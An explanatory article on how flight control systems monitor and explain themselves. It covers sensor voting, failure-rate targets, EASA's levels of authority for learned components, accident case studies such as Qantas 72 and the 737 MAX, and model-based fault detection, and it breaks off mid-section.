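# Self-monitoring and self-explanation in autonomous aircraft and flight control systems

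## What flight control systems do and how they monitor and explain themselves

A flight control system moves an aircraft's control surfaces in response to commands from a pilot or a computer. The elevators raise and lower the nose, the ailerons roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose from side to side. On most modern airliners, computers process the pilot's inputs and send commands to these surfaces. On an autonomous aircraft, the computers also choose the flight path.

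The computers check the equipment as well as run it. They compare sensor readings, confirm that a surface moved as far as commanded, and test whether other computers still respond. In self-monitoring, a system checks its own inputs, outputs, internal state or behaviour while it operates. The component that does the checking is called a monitor. Self-explanation is the information a system gives about what it is doing, why, and how far people can rely on its output. It can be a warning light, a line of text on a cockpit display, or a recording that investigators study after an accident.

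### The control loop

Flight control runs as a loop, which the computers repeat many times a second. It starts with sensors, and many of these measure the quantity of interest only indirectly. Airspeed is a good example. A forward-facing pitot tube takes in the total pressure of the oncoming air, *p*ₜ, and a port on the aircraft's side takes in the static pressure, *p*ₛ. At low speeds the computer then works out

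*V* = √(2(*p*ₜ − *p*ₛ)/ρ),

where ρ is the density of the air. If ice blocks the tube, the formula still produces a number, and nothing about the number itself shows that it is wrong.

The next step is the state estimate, the computer's best guess at the aircraft's attitude, speed, position and rates of turn. It combines readings from sensors with different weaknesses. Gyroscopes follow quick movements well but drift over minutes, while accelerometers do not drift in that way but pick up every manoeuvre and bump. An estimator therefore relies mainly on the gyroscopes for fast changes and uses the accelerometers to correct the drift.

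A control law, which is a formula or set of formulas, then compares the estimate with a target and calculates a command. A very simple law for pitch is

δ = *K*₁(θ_target − θ) − *K*₂*q*.

Here δ is the elevator deflection, θ the pitch angle and *q* the rate at which the nose is rising. The first term drives the nose towards the target, and the second damps the motion so that it does not overshoot. *K*₁ and *K*₂ are gains, which designers usually vary with airspeed because the force on a deflected surface grows roughly with the square of the speed. Hydraulic or electric actuators move the surface, the sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the loop repeats. An error can therefore spread far from its source. For example, if the airspeed reads too low, the gains will be too high, and the elevator will move too far for the aircraft's actual speed.

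### Fly-by-wire, autopilots and redundancy

In older aircraft, cables and rods connect the pilot's stick to the control surfaces. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which use a control law to calculate how the surfaces should move. This lets designers build in protections, which are limits that keep a command from taking the aircraft too slow, too fast or too steeply banked. When the computers lose the data a protection needs, they can fall back on a simpler control law with fewer limits, which changes how the aircraft handles.

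Fly-by-wire also takes away some of what a pilot could once feel through the stick. Without a mechanical link, a pilot may not notice that an elevator has nearly reached the end of its travel, or that the computers have changed to another control law. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, addressed both problems for the Embraer ERJ 190-300 by issuing special conditions, which are extra requirements for features that the existing rules did not foresee. The Federal Register's *Special Conditions* (2016) for that jet's electronic flight controls cover control surface position awareness and multiple modes of operation.

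An autopilot adds an outer loop around this inner one. It compares the aircraft's altitude, heading or track with the values the pilot selected, and sends pitch and bank targets to the inner loop. If the pilot selects 10,000 feet, for example, the autopilot keeps adjusting the inner loop's target to reach and hold that altitude.

These functions would be fragile if each depended on a single component, so designers duplicate the equipment. The older European guidance on system safety, *AMJ 25.1309*, defines redundancy as a way to keep a system working after any single failure, or some other defined number of failures, and gives flight control systems, engines and hydraulics as examples. It also warns that a single design technique is rarely enough. Spare equipment helps only if a monitor detects the failure and brings the spare into use.

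### One bad reading, from detection to report

Suppose an aircraft with three airspeed channels is flying at 250 knots when ice crystals block the third channel's pitot tube. Its reading falls to 180 knots while the other two stay near 250. When the disagreement persists, the monitor discards the third channel, and the control law continues with the other two. If the second reading then begins to fall as well, the monitor can detect that the two remaining channels disagree, but it can't determine from that alone which one is faulty.

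At this point the computers can no longer provide protections that depend on airspeed. A high-speed protection, for instance, raises the nose when the aircraft goes too fast, so a false high reading could make it slow a healthy aircraft towards a stall. The computers therefore switch the protection off, change to gains that do not need airspeed, and display messages that the airspeeds disagree and that the protection no longer works. The detection and the switch are self-monitoring, and the messages are self-explanation. Pilots learn from the messages what changed, why, and which instrument to distrust, but not the true airspeed, which the system does not have.

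Engineers examining the same event afterwards would want much more detail, such as each channel's raw pressures and when each comparison failed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in Europe, makes this distinction in its guidance on machine learning. Operational explainability is for the people using a system, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, and has to suit the time they have. Development and post-operations explainability is for developers, certifiers, maintainers and accident investigators, who need detail about the system's inner workings that would be useless to a pilot during an approach.

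A monitor can give a false alarm, which reports a fault that is absent, or make a missed detection, which leaves a present fault unreported. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more likely. For example, the readings of two healthy sensors might differ by normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the monitor makes fifty independent comparisons a second and sounds an alarm whenever the difference exceeds 3σ, it will give a false alarm about every seven seconds. A threshold of 6σ cuts that to about once in 2,800 hours, but a fault that shifts one reading by 2σ would then go unreported for about ten minutes on average. With the 3σ threshold, it would usually be reported within a second. Designers often also require a disagreement to last for a set period before the alarm sounds, which removes many false alarms but delays every true one.

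The FAA issued one of its *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A*, which are mandatory safety orders, after a modular avionics unit failed on an Embraer E2 jet. The unit is a cabinet of electronics that several aircraft systems share. The crew received advisory messages about a brake fault, but the loss of normal braking that followed went undetected until the pilots pressed the brakes. The order adds new procedures to the flight manual, which require pilots to infer the loss of normal braking from the unit's failure because the display did not make it clear.

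Another FAA directive for the same family describes a case closer to a false alarm. Simulations, analysis and one event in service showed that vertical gusts of a certain strength and frequency can activate the stall warning and the limiter on angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). The case is hard to classify because a gust does briefly change the angle of attack, so the sensor may have measured correctly and the activation may still have been unwanted.

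Redundancy is vulnerable to common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent components at once. If each of three airspeed probes fails independently once in 10,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a trillion (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹²). If icing blocks all three together once in a million hours, that is a million times more likely than three independent failures in the same hour, and a fourth identical probe would hardly help. A programming mistake shared by every computer has the same effect.

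### How rare a failure must be

Regulators set the required reliability of each function according to how much harm its loss could do. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* (the current American guidance for large aeroplanes) and its European counterpart sort failure conditions into classes. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, regardless of which faults caused it. The table lists the usual classes, each with its European probability limit and the development assurance level (DAL) normally assigned to it.

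| Severity | Typical effect | Limit, average per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None on safety | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin or more work; possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; crew may be unable to cope accurately; a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million | B |
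| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The one-in-a-billion figure is a limit for each failure condition that could cause a fatal accident, not for the aircraft as a whole. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal is less than one accident per ten million flight hours from all the aircraft's systems together. The calculation assumes that a large aircraft has about a hundred such failure conditions, a round number, and divides the total equally among them, so each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹).

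A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for thirty years accumulate 90 million hours. At the catastrophic limit, a given condition would be expected to occur 0.09 times in the life of that fleet. This fits the definition of "extremely improbable" given by Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, as not expected to occur during the operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. At the hazardous limit, the expected number is nine across the fleet, though the event remains very unlikely for any one aircraft. The total risk also depends heavily on the assumed hundred conditions. If all of them were exactly at the catastrophic limit, the fleet would be expected to have nine catastrophic accidents.

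Besides estimating probabilities, designers must assume that any single component or connection could fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, as Sassofia (2024) explains in a separate note on the European guidance. Even a very reliable part therefore cannot be the only protection against a catastrophe.

Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A program with a mistake in it fails every time the same conditions arise, and no one can predict how often they will. Safety assessors therefore usually treat only hardware as failing at random, as EASA explains, and do not assign software a failure rate. They rely on a disciplined development process to keep the risk of mistakes low enough, and on the system's architecture to contain those that remain. The development assurance level grades the rigor of this process. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, sets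 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. A level A grade is evidence of how people built and checked the software, not a measured failure rate of one in a billion.

### Conventional automation and learned components

Most certified flight control automation is conventional, meaning that engineers wrote its rules and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement it serves. A learned component, such as a neural network that picks out a runway in a camera image, gets its behaviour from training data. No engineer wrote the rule that separates runway from road, so a reviewer has no line of code to check for it. Werner (2026) argues in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that existing standards such as DO-178 are insufficient because development now starts from data instead of requirements. In a paper for a September 2026 conference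 of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) adds that such systems may be sensitive to changes in their surroundings and that users may trust them too much or too little.

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, initially rules out learned components at levels A and B. It also covers only models that stay frozen after approval, which excludes components that keep learning in flight.

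The agency separately classifies systems with learned components by how much authority they hold. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without another party's approval. "End user" means the pilot, controller or operator. Level 0 comes from the 2026 conference paper, and the other levels come from Issue 02.

| Level | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|
| 0: background information | No decision is involved; the system gathers and analyses data without direct contact with a user | Nothing to override |
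| 1A: augmentation | The human, with better information | The human has full authority |
| 1B: assistance | The human, choosing among options the system offers, such as a suggested radio frequency | The human has full authority |
| 2A: cooperation | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The human can check every decision and stop every action, for example by abandoning an automatic landing |
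| 2B: collaboration | Human and system share decisions, as with a virtual co-pilot | The human can intervene in every action but holds only partial authority |
| 3A: safeguarded | The system | The human, for selected decisions, when an alert shows that safety requires it |
| 3B: non-supervised | The system | No human |

The level is a fixed label for the most the system can do. Unlike an autopilot's modes, it does not change in flight. A developer who is unsure which level applies must assume the higher one.

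Level 3A matters most for self-monitoring. The example in Issue 02 is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. At level 2, a person watches the system and may notice trouble that no monitor caught. At level 3A, a missed detection can also remove the human safeguard, because the operator gets no prompt to step in. Issue 02 names the level 3 categories but gives no detailed guidance for them. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, explores level 3 and systems whose user is remote or absent. According to a blogger's summary, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft includes an independent oversight system to replace the human supervisor.

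### What is flying or approved in December 2026

Automation already performs some of the most demanding parts of a flight. Airliners have landed automatically in fog for decades, and Garmin's Autoland can land a light aircraft if the pilot is incapacitated. Take-off stayed manual for longer. On 30 November 2026, Embraer announced that Brazil's aviation authority had certified its automatic take-off system for the E195-E2, which the manufacturer called a first for a commercial aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Embraer’s Automatic Takeoff System Earns Brazilian Certification*).

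The system engages when the pilots push the thrust levers to the take-off position. It then controls bank and pitch, including the rotation that lifts the nose off the runway. The pilots still steer along the runway, and the system helps limit heading errors. Once the aircraft is airborne, the system also takes over directional tracking. Embraer says that more consistent rotation lets an airline carry more payload from short runways.

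Ordinary take-off rules allow for differences in how pilots raise the nose, or rotate, whereas the FAA's proposed conditions for automatic take-off deal with sensor accuracy and system tolerances, according to Airways Magazine's *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff*. Brazil requires that a take-off with one engine out and the largest expected error in rotation speed still fit within the distance in the flight manual. Because the system raises the nose at the rotation speed, pilots watching the airspeed know when to expect the movement and can see if it doesn't happen. The FAA's comment period closed on 27 November, and American approval is still pending. Neither report mentions a learned component.

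Merlin, a company developing an autonomous flight system for smaller aircraft, combines both kinds of software. The system has yet to receive final certification, but *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company completed the third stage of a software review by New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. This stage examined whether Merlin had tested and verified the software against its requirements. It covered the computer that directs the flight path and a communication system that interprets air traffic controllers' speech and composes replies. The communication system uses machine learning to process language, and for that part Merlin and the authority have agreed only on what evidence regulators will need.

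The communication system can turn a spoken heading, altitude or airspeed into a command for the flight control computer. This puts a learned component upstream of the control loop. If that component got an altitude wrong, the aircraft could climb to the wrong height while every sensor read correctly and every surface moved as commanded, so a monitor that checked only the loop would find no fault.

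## Comparing redundant sensors and computers

A monitor inside the control loop can only compare one signal with another and treat a large difference as evidence of a fault. The oldest way to do this is to use several sensors that measure the same quantity and several computers that perform the same calculation.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described one such system, the Airbus A330's, in detail after an accident in 2008. Three primary and two secondary computers share the control surfaces, and three air data units supply them with measurements. One primary computer acts as master and calculates the orders for every surface. The others help carry out the orders, and another primary computer can take over as master.

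### Built-in tests

A flight control computer tests itself at power-up, before it takes control. Typical tests write a pattern into memory and read it back, or recompute a checksum, a number that changes if the stored program changes. Others briefly move an actuator to confirm that it responds. Many of these tests would be unsafe in flight, so airborne tests are less intrusive. A watchdog timer restarts or disconnects a processor that stops responding, and range checks reject impossible values. Sensor units also flag each value they send as valid or invalid, and the A330's primary computers ignore values flagged as invalid.

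Built-in tests need no second copy of the equipment, but each one checks for a fault that an engineer anticipated. They are also poor at detecting faults that come and go. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2009), an interim report on the same accident, reviewed the faults that Qantas crews had reported in the A330's air data units. In most cases maintenance staff found nothing wrong afterwards, and the units went back into service and worked normally.

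### Command and monitor pairs

Each A330 flight control computer contains two channels, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and input circuits. The command channel calculates an order and sends it out. The monitor channel repeats the calculation from its own inputs and compares the results.

In the master computer, the two channels compare their commands. If these differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the whole computer drops out and another becomes master. A separate comparison covers each moving surface. For the elevator, the monitor channel calculates where the surface should be and checks this against the position sensors. If a difference persists, the computer stops controlling the elevator but keeps its other functions, and a fault message identifies the computer and the surface. Control of the elevators then passes to the next computer in the sequence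 primary 1, primary 2, secondary 1, secondary 2.

A disagreement does not show which channel is wrong, so both have to stop. That is acceptable only while another computer is available.

Airbus deliberately left the channels' clocks unsynchronised. The channels therefore read the sensors at slightly different moments, which makes a brief disturbance less likely to corrupt both in the same way. It also means that two healthy channels rarely agree exactly. If the angle of attack is changing at 5 degrees a second and the channels sample it 20 milliseconds apart, their inputs differ by 0.1 degrees. The threshold has to allow for this normal difference.

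### Middle-value selection

With three sensors, a computer can keep working through a fault instead of stopping. The usual method is to take the median, or middle value. Suppose three angle-of-attack readings are 2.3, 2.5 and 50.6 degrees. Their average is 18.5, which is useless, but their median is 2.5.

If one of three sensors is faulty, the median of their readings still cannot fall outside the range of the two healthy readings. Call the healthy readings *a* and *b*, with *a* ≤ *b*, and the faulty reading *x*. If *x* is below *a*, the median is *a*. If *x* is above *b*, the median is *b*. Otherwise the median is *x*, which lies between *a* and *b*.

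This hides the fault without removing it, and a second failure could then do damage. The A330's computers therefore check 25 times a second how far each reading is from the median. If an angle-of-attack value stays beyond a threshold distance from the median for more than one second, they reject that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. The pilots receive no warning or caution message about the rejection.

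Engineers call the one-second wait a confirmation time. Because of it, the monitor never rejects a unit for a fault that lasts less than a second, no matter how large the error is or how often it recurs.

### How two frozen vanes outvote a good one

An angle-of-attack vane is a small fin on the side of the nose that turns with the airflow. Ice can lock it in place. Suppose the true angle is 9.0 degrees, vanes 1 and 2 have frozen at 4.1, and vane 3 reads correctly. Some computers measure each reading's distance from the median and others use the mean, so the table gives both distances.

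| Vane | Reading | Distance from median (4.1°) | Distance from mean (5.7°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, frozen | 4.1° | 0° | 1.6° |
| 2, frozen | 4.1° | 0° | 1.6° |
| 3, working | 9.0° | 4.9° | 3.3° |

With a threshold of 3 degrees, both methods identify vane 3 as faulty. Once the confirmation time has passed, the computer rejects the only correct sensor and continues with 4.1 degrees, which is 4.9 degrees too low. Because the two remaining vanes agree exactly, the comparison will find no further fault, even if the true angle rises to 15 degrees and the wing stalls.

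The guarantee fails here because it holds only when a single reading is wrong. According to the ATSB, Airbus recognized when it designed the A330 that two angle-of-attack values could go wrong by similar amounts and cause the computers to reject the correct one. It judged a simultaneous failure of two units to be extremely improbable. That estimate is reasonable for unrelated electronic faults, but ice can affect two vanes on the same flight.

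Voting among redundant sensors can give the wrong result even when every sensor is working. On the A330, vane 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two right-hand vanes can shift together and outvote vane 1, even if vane 1 is closest to the truth. Airbus therefore used the average of vanes 1 and 2 instead of the median for this one measurement.

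### Reverting to simpler control laws

Airbus aircraft have three main levels of control law. As German investigators explain in the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015) on an A321, normal law includes all the protections, alternate law keeps some, and direct law has none. (The BFU is Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation.)

The A330 can switch to alternate law for several reasons, including an angle-of-attack input below −10 or above +30 degrees. Alternate law removes the stall protection, so false data can no longer trigger it and push the nose down. The pilots must then avoid a stall themselves, as the crew of Air France flight 447 had to do in 2009 after ice blocked the pitot tubes.

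### Dissimilar hardware and software

Airbus gave the A330's primary and secondary computers different hardware and software to guard against programming mistakes shared by every computer. It also had separate teams write the programs for the command and monitor channels, so a coding error should affect only one of the two channels being compared.

But the two teams worked from the same specification, and an error in it will appear in both programs. If each program failed on one input in 10,000 and the failures were independent, they would fail together on one input in 100 million. If a tenth of each program's failures came from the shared specification, they would fail together on about one input in 100,000, a thousand times as often.

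Independently written programs can also share coding errors. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program, written separately by students, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Dissimilar computers also usually rely on the same sensors, and sensors from different makers are still exposed to the same weather.

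### Qantas flight 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet towards Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, very inaccurate values. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched sharply nose-down, throwing people against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011). The unit had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, and it marked the resulting air data as valid. Its built-in tests covered almost every potential problem but could not detect this fault.

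The computers did compare the three angle-of-attack values. To keep a bad reading out of the average of vanes 1 and 2, they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds whenever either vane strayed too far from the median. Investigators and Airbus reconstructed how the false data got through:

1. A spike from vane 1 started the hold, with the stored value at 2.3 degrees. The spike ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
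2. After 1.2 seconds the hold ended. For one sample, the computers accepted the average of vanes 1 and 2 without checking it against the median or limiting how fast it could change.
3. A second spike of 50.6 degrees was present at that moment. Averaged with the correct 2.3 degrees from vane 2, it gave about 26 degrees.
4. When the spike ended, the limit on the rate of change came back into force and slowed the return to the true value.

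The averaging also made matters worse by keeping the stall protection active, because 26 degrees was within the range for normal law and 50.6 would have been outside it. The stall protection moved the elevator by 4 degrees, and a separate function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 more. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' sticks had no effect on pitch.

Dissimilar software did not help, because the flaw was in the algorithm that both channels followed. The monitor channel reported a fault about two seconds after the pitch-down began, but only because the unsynchronised channels had ended their holds at slightly different times. Primary computer 2 then took over the elevators with the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later it commanded a second pitch-down. Further fault reports switched the system to alternate law, which removed the stall protection and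 so limited the second elevator movement to about 6 degrees.

The ATSB, quoted in *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, traced the flaw to a redesign that followed a problem in flight testing. Peer reviews, simulations and the safety assessment did not detect it. The ATSB (2011) found that Airbus had not fully considered the possible effects of frequent data spikes.

The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous and considered the event rare enough to meet the certification limit of one in 10 million flight hours. One occurrence in 28 million hours gives a rate of about 0.36 per 10 million, but with only one event, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 2 per 10 million, which is above the limit. The air data unit failures were also unevenly spread, as two of the three known cases in 128 million unit hours involved the same unit on the same aircraft, in 2006 and 2008.

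Airbus first told crews to switch off an affected unit. It then removed the 1.2-second hold (ATSB, *Safety issue*, 2011) and added more comparisons among the three values. The new software also rejects a unit whose value oscillates, including in repeated short spikes. The maker of the air data unit agreed to improve its built-in tests.

### Lufthansa flight 1829: the good sensor rejected

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 with 109 people on board was climbing out of Bilbao when angle-of-attack vanes 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The aircraft's computers checked each vane's value against the mean of all three. For several minutes they rejected none, because the third value stayed close enough to the frozen ones.

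The angle at which the stall protection activates falls as the aircraft approaches the speed of sound, so a frozen reading that is harmless at low speed can exceed this limit as the aircraft accelerates. By the time the crew disconnected the autopilot, the limit had fallen to 4.2 degrees and the computers' value was 0.3 degrees higher, so the protection pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled back on the stick, but the descent reached 4,000 feet a minute before the captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

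About a minute after the protection activated, the computers rejected unit 3, the only one with a working vane. The onboard fault message also referred to the third angle-of-attack sensor. The crew had to keep pulling on the stick to hold altitude and found no procedure for their situation.

The individual values from all three units, which the aircraft had automatically sent to the airline's technicians, helped more. The technicians first suggested turning off unit 3 if necessary, which changed nothing. After studying the values, they realised that vanes 1 and 2 might have frozen. When the crew turned off unit 2, about 55 minutes after the trouble began, the system went into alternate law, the protection stopped and the autopilot worked again. The BFU records that later examination of the vanes found no contamination, damage or defect that explained the blockage.

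In December 2014 Airbus issued a procedure, which EASA made mandatory, that tells pilots to turn off two of the three air data units. This forces alternate law and so disables the protection, which would otherwise act on false data. EASA's *ATA 34 Navigation* (2015), a directive on replacing the vanes, superseded the order to use this procedure.

Blocked vanes can also keep a protection from activating when the crew needs it. In November 2008, an A320 stalled during low-speed checks near Perpignan, killing seven people. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the French investigation, the crew did not know that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors.

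### The Boeing 737 MAX: no comparison where it mattered

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) used only one at a time, without checking the other. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the angle of attack was too high in manual flight with the flaps retracted. It used the vane on the same side as the active flight control computer, and the computers alternated between flights.

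On 29 October 2018, the left vane of Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report that an earlier repair had left the vane wrongly calibrated. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots used the trim switches on the control column to raise it, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

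On 10 March 2019, the left angle-of-attack reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after take-off, while the right one stayed near 15. MCAS activated again, and 157 people died. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributes the false reading to an electrical fault, but the American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor's vane.

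Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. The company assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond quickly with an existing procedure. The Indonesian investigators criticised this assumption and MCAS's reliance on a single vane.

The aircraft was supposed to compare the vanes' readings and display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when they differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, which most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017 but left the correction for a later update.

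A working alert would not have stopped MCAS, since it only informed the crew, but it might have helped before the first accident. Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft the previous evening with the same faulty vane and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators pointed out that without the alert, those pilots could not report the disagreement, and the mechanics had no message directing them to the vane.

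The redesigned software, which the FAA made mandatory in November 2020, compares the readings from both vanes and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. This is the logic of a command and monitor pair. MCAS can now activate only once for each episode of high angle of attack, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The disagreement alert works on every aircraft. A US law of December 2022 also requires Boeing to add a third angle-of-attack value, which software calculates from other measurements.

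### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The A320 lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. This account comes from the NTSB's text, republished by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). The BEA, the French investigation bureau, adds in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* that the movement lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened while control was passing between the aircraft's two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

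JetBlue told the FAA that a pitch fault message for ELAC 2 had appeared, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. The airline's technical staff used the flight recorder data to identify that computer as the cause, and replaced it. The message suggests that a monitor detected something, but investigators have not published which signals it compared or whether it reacted before or after the nose dropped.

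Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025), an alert to operators, attributes the vulnerability to one model of the computer, ELAC B, when it runs software version L104 and is exposed to solar flares. Earlier software versions on the same hardware are unaffected. Airbus (2025) also said publicly that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls.

High-energy particles from space produce showers of secondary particles in the upper atmosphere, and one of these can flip a bit stored in a chip without damaging the hardware. Software can guard against this by keeping three copies of an important value and taking a majority vote, or by storing extra bits that reveal a change. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a contributor to an engineers' mailing list guessed that L104 had introduced new functions without such protection for all their critical data. That would explain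 why the older software is immune, but no investigator has confirmed the guess.

Airbus concluded that in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overstress the aircraft's structure, so the response was much larger than the loss of altitude might suggest. On 28 November 2025, EASA ordered airlines to remove L104 from the affected aircraft before their next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The FAA issued a matching order, later published as *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026). About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The work took around three hours per aircraft, and fewer than 100 still needed it when Flying published *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*.

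Most of them went back to the previous version, L103+. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update designed to protect against in-flight loss* explains that the update airlines gave up was itself a safety measure.

The cause has not been confirmed. The NTSB describes a concern about the ELAC's software design as a "possible contributing factor", and its investigation is still open. EASA's *ATA 27* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, also describes a malfunction of the computer as a possible factor and does not mention solar radiation. The directive keeps the ban on L104 in the affected aircraft, but lets airlines install newer approved computers instead of returning to L103+.

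## Detecting faults with a mathematical model of the aircraft

Voting fails when two of three sensors agree on a wrong value, as when the two frozen vanes outvoted the working one. But the aircraft can also calculate the angle of attack from other sensors. In steady, wings-level flight through still air, the angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the climb angle. If the gyroscopes give a pitch angle of 12 degrees, and the airspeed and rate of climb give a climb angle of 3 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 9 degrees. The frozen vanes read 4.1 degrees, so the aircraft can detect that both are wrong.

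Engineers call this method analytical redundancy because a calculation takes the place of a spare sensor. *Fault Detection and Tolerant Control for Aero2 2D0F Two-rotor Helicopter* (2024) distinguishes it from hardware redundancy and from signal processing, which checks the measured signals for known symptoms of a fault.

### Residuals and what their pattern reveals

The residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the aircraft predicts:

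*r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *ŷ*ₖ.

Here *y*ₖ is the reading at sample *k* and *ŷ*ₖ is the model's prediction for the same moment. If the sensor is healthy and the model is accurate, the residual stays close to zero apart from noise.

A single residual can show that there is a fault, and several together can often identify it. The table continues the example. The predicted angle is 9 degrees unless the fault affects the prediction.

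| Cause | Vane 1 residual | Vane 2 residual | Vane 3 residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanes 1 and 2 frozen at 4.1° | −4.9° | −4.9° | 0° |
| Vane 3 reads 3° too high | 0° | 0° | +3° |
| Measured pitch angle is 2° too high | −2° | −2° | −2° |
| Downdraught lowers the angle of attack by 2° | −2° | −2° | −2° |

The last two rows are identical, so these residuals can't distinguish a faulty pitch measurement from moving air. At 400 knots, a downdraught of about 24 feet a second would produce the 2-degree change. A monitor could wait for the gust to pass, or compare the measured pitch angle with one from another source.

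### Prediction with a Kalman filter

The simple formula for angle of attack works only in steady flight. A Kalman filter can follow manoeuvres because it carries an estimate of the aircraft's motion from one sample to the next. At each sample the computer performs three calculations:

1. It predicts the new state from the old one: *x̂*ₖ⁻ = *Fx̂*ₖ₋₁ + *Bu*ₖ₋₁.
2. It calculates the residuals: *r*ₖ = *y*ₖ − *Hx̂*ₖ⁻.
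3. It corrects the prediction: *x̂*ₖ = *x̂*ₖ⁻ + *K*ₖ*r*ₖ.

The state *x̂* lists estimated quantities, such as angle of attack and pitch rate, and the minus sign marks a prediction that the computer has not yet corrected. The list *u* holds the commands to the control surfaces. The matrix *F* describes how the aircraft moves without new commands, *B* describes the effect of commands, and *H* converts the state into expected sensor readings. The gain *K*ₖ sets how far the residuals shift the estimate, and is large when the sensors are precise compared with the model.

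The filter also calculates how large the residuals should be when there is no fault. Their expected covariance is *S*ₖ = *HP*ₖ*H*ᵀ + *R*, where *P*ₖ is the uncertainty of the prediction, *R* is the sensor noise and ᵀ denotes the transpose.

The third step can hide a fault, because it pulls the estimate towards the faulty reading. Suppose a filter has one sensor, a gain of 0.1 and a model in which the measured quantity stays constant. If the sensor suddenly develops an error, the estimate moves most of the way to the faulty reading within 25 samples, or half a second at 50 samples a second, and only 7% of the error remains in the residual. If the sensor drifts slowly, the residual may never become large.

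Designers can guard against a sensor failure by running several filters side by side, each of which ignores a different sensor. If sensor 2 fails, the filter that ignores it still predicts the other readings well, while the filters that use it start to show larger residuals. This identifies the failed sensor and leaves the aircraft with an estimate that the failure hasn't affected.

### Deciding when a residual is too large

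The chi-square test combines all the residuals at one moment into a single number:

*J*ₖ = *r*ₖᵀ*S*ₖ⁻¹*r*ₖ.

If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, *J*ₖ follows a chi-square distribution with *m* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of sensor readings. The designer picks a tolerable false alarm probability and reads the threshold from that distribution. With one sensor, *J*ₖ is (*r*ₖ/σ)², where σ is the residual's standard deviation without a fault, so a threshold of 9 is a three-sigma limit.

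With several sensors, the test also uses how their residuals normally vary together. Suppose two residuals each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The threshold that matches the three-sigma false alarm rate is *J* = 11.8. Values of +2 and +2 give *J* = 4.2, which is below the threshold, but values of +2 and −2 give *J* = 80, which is far above it, even though neither residual would cross a three-sigma limit by itself.

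For a small, lasting fault, a monitor can do better by accumulating evidence over time. The cumulative-sum test keeps a running total:

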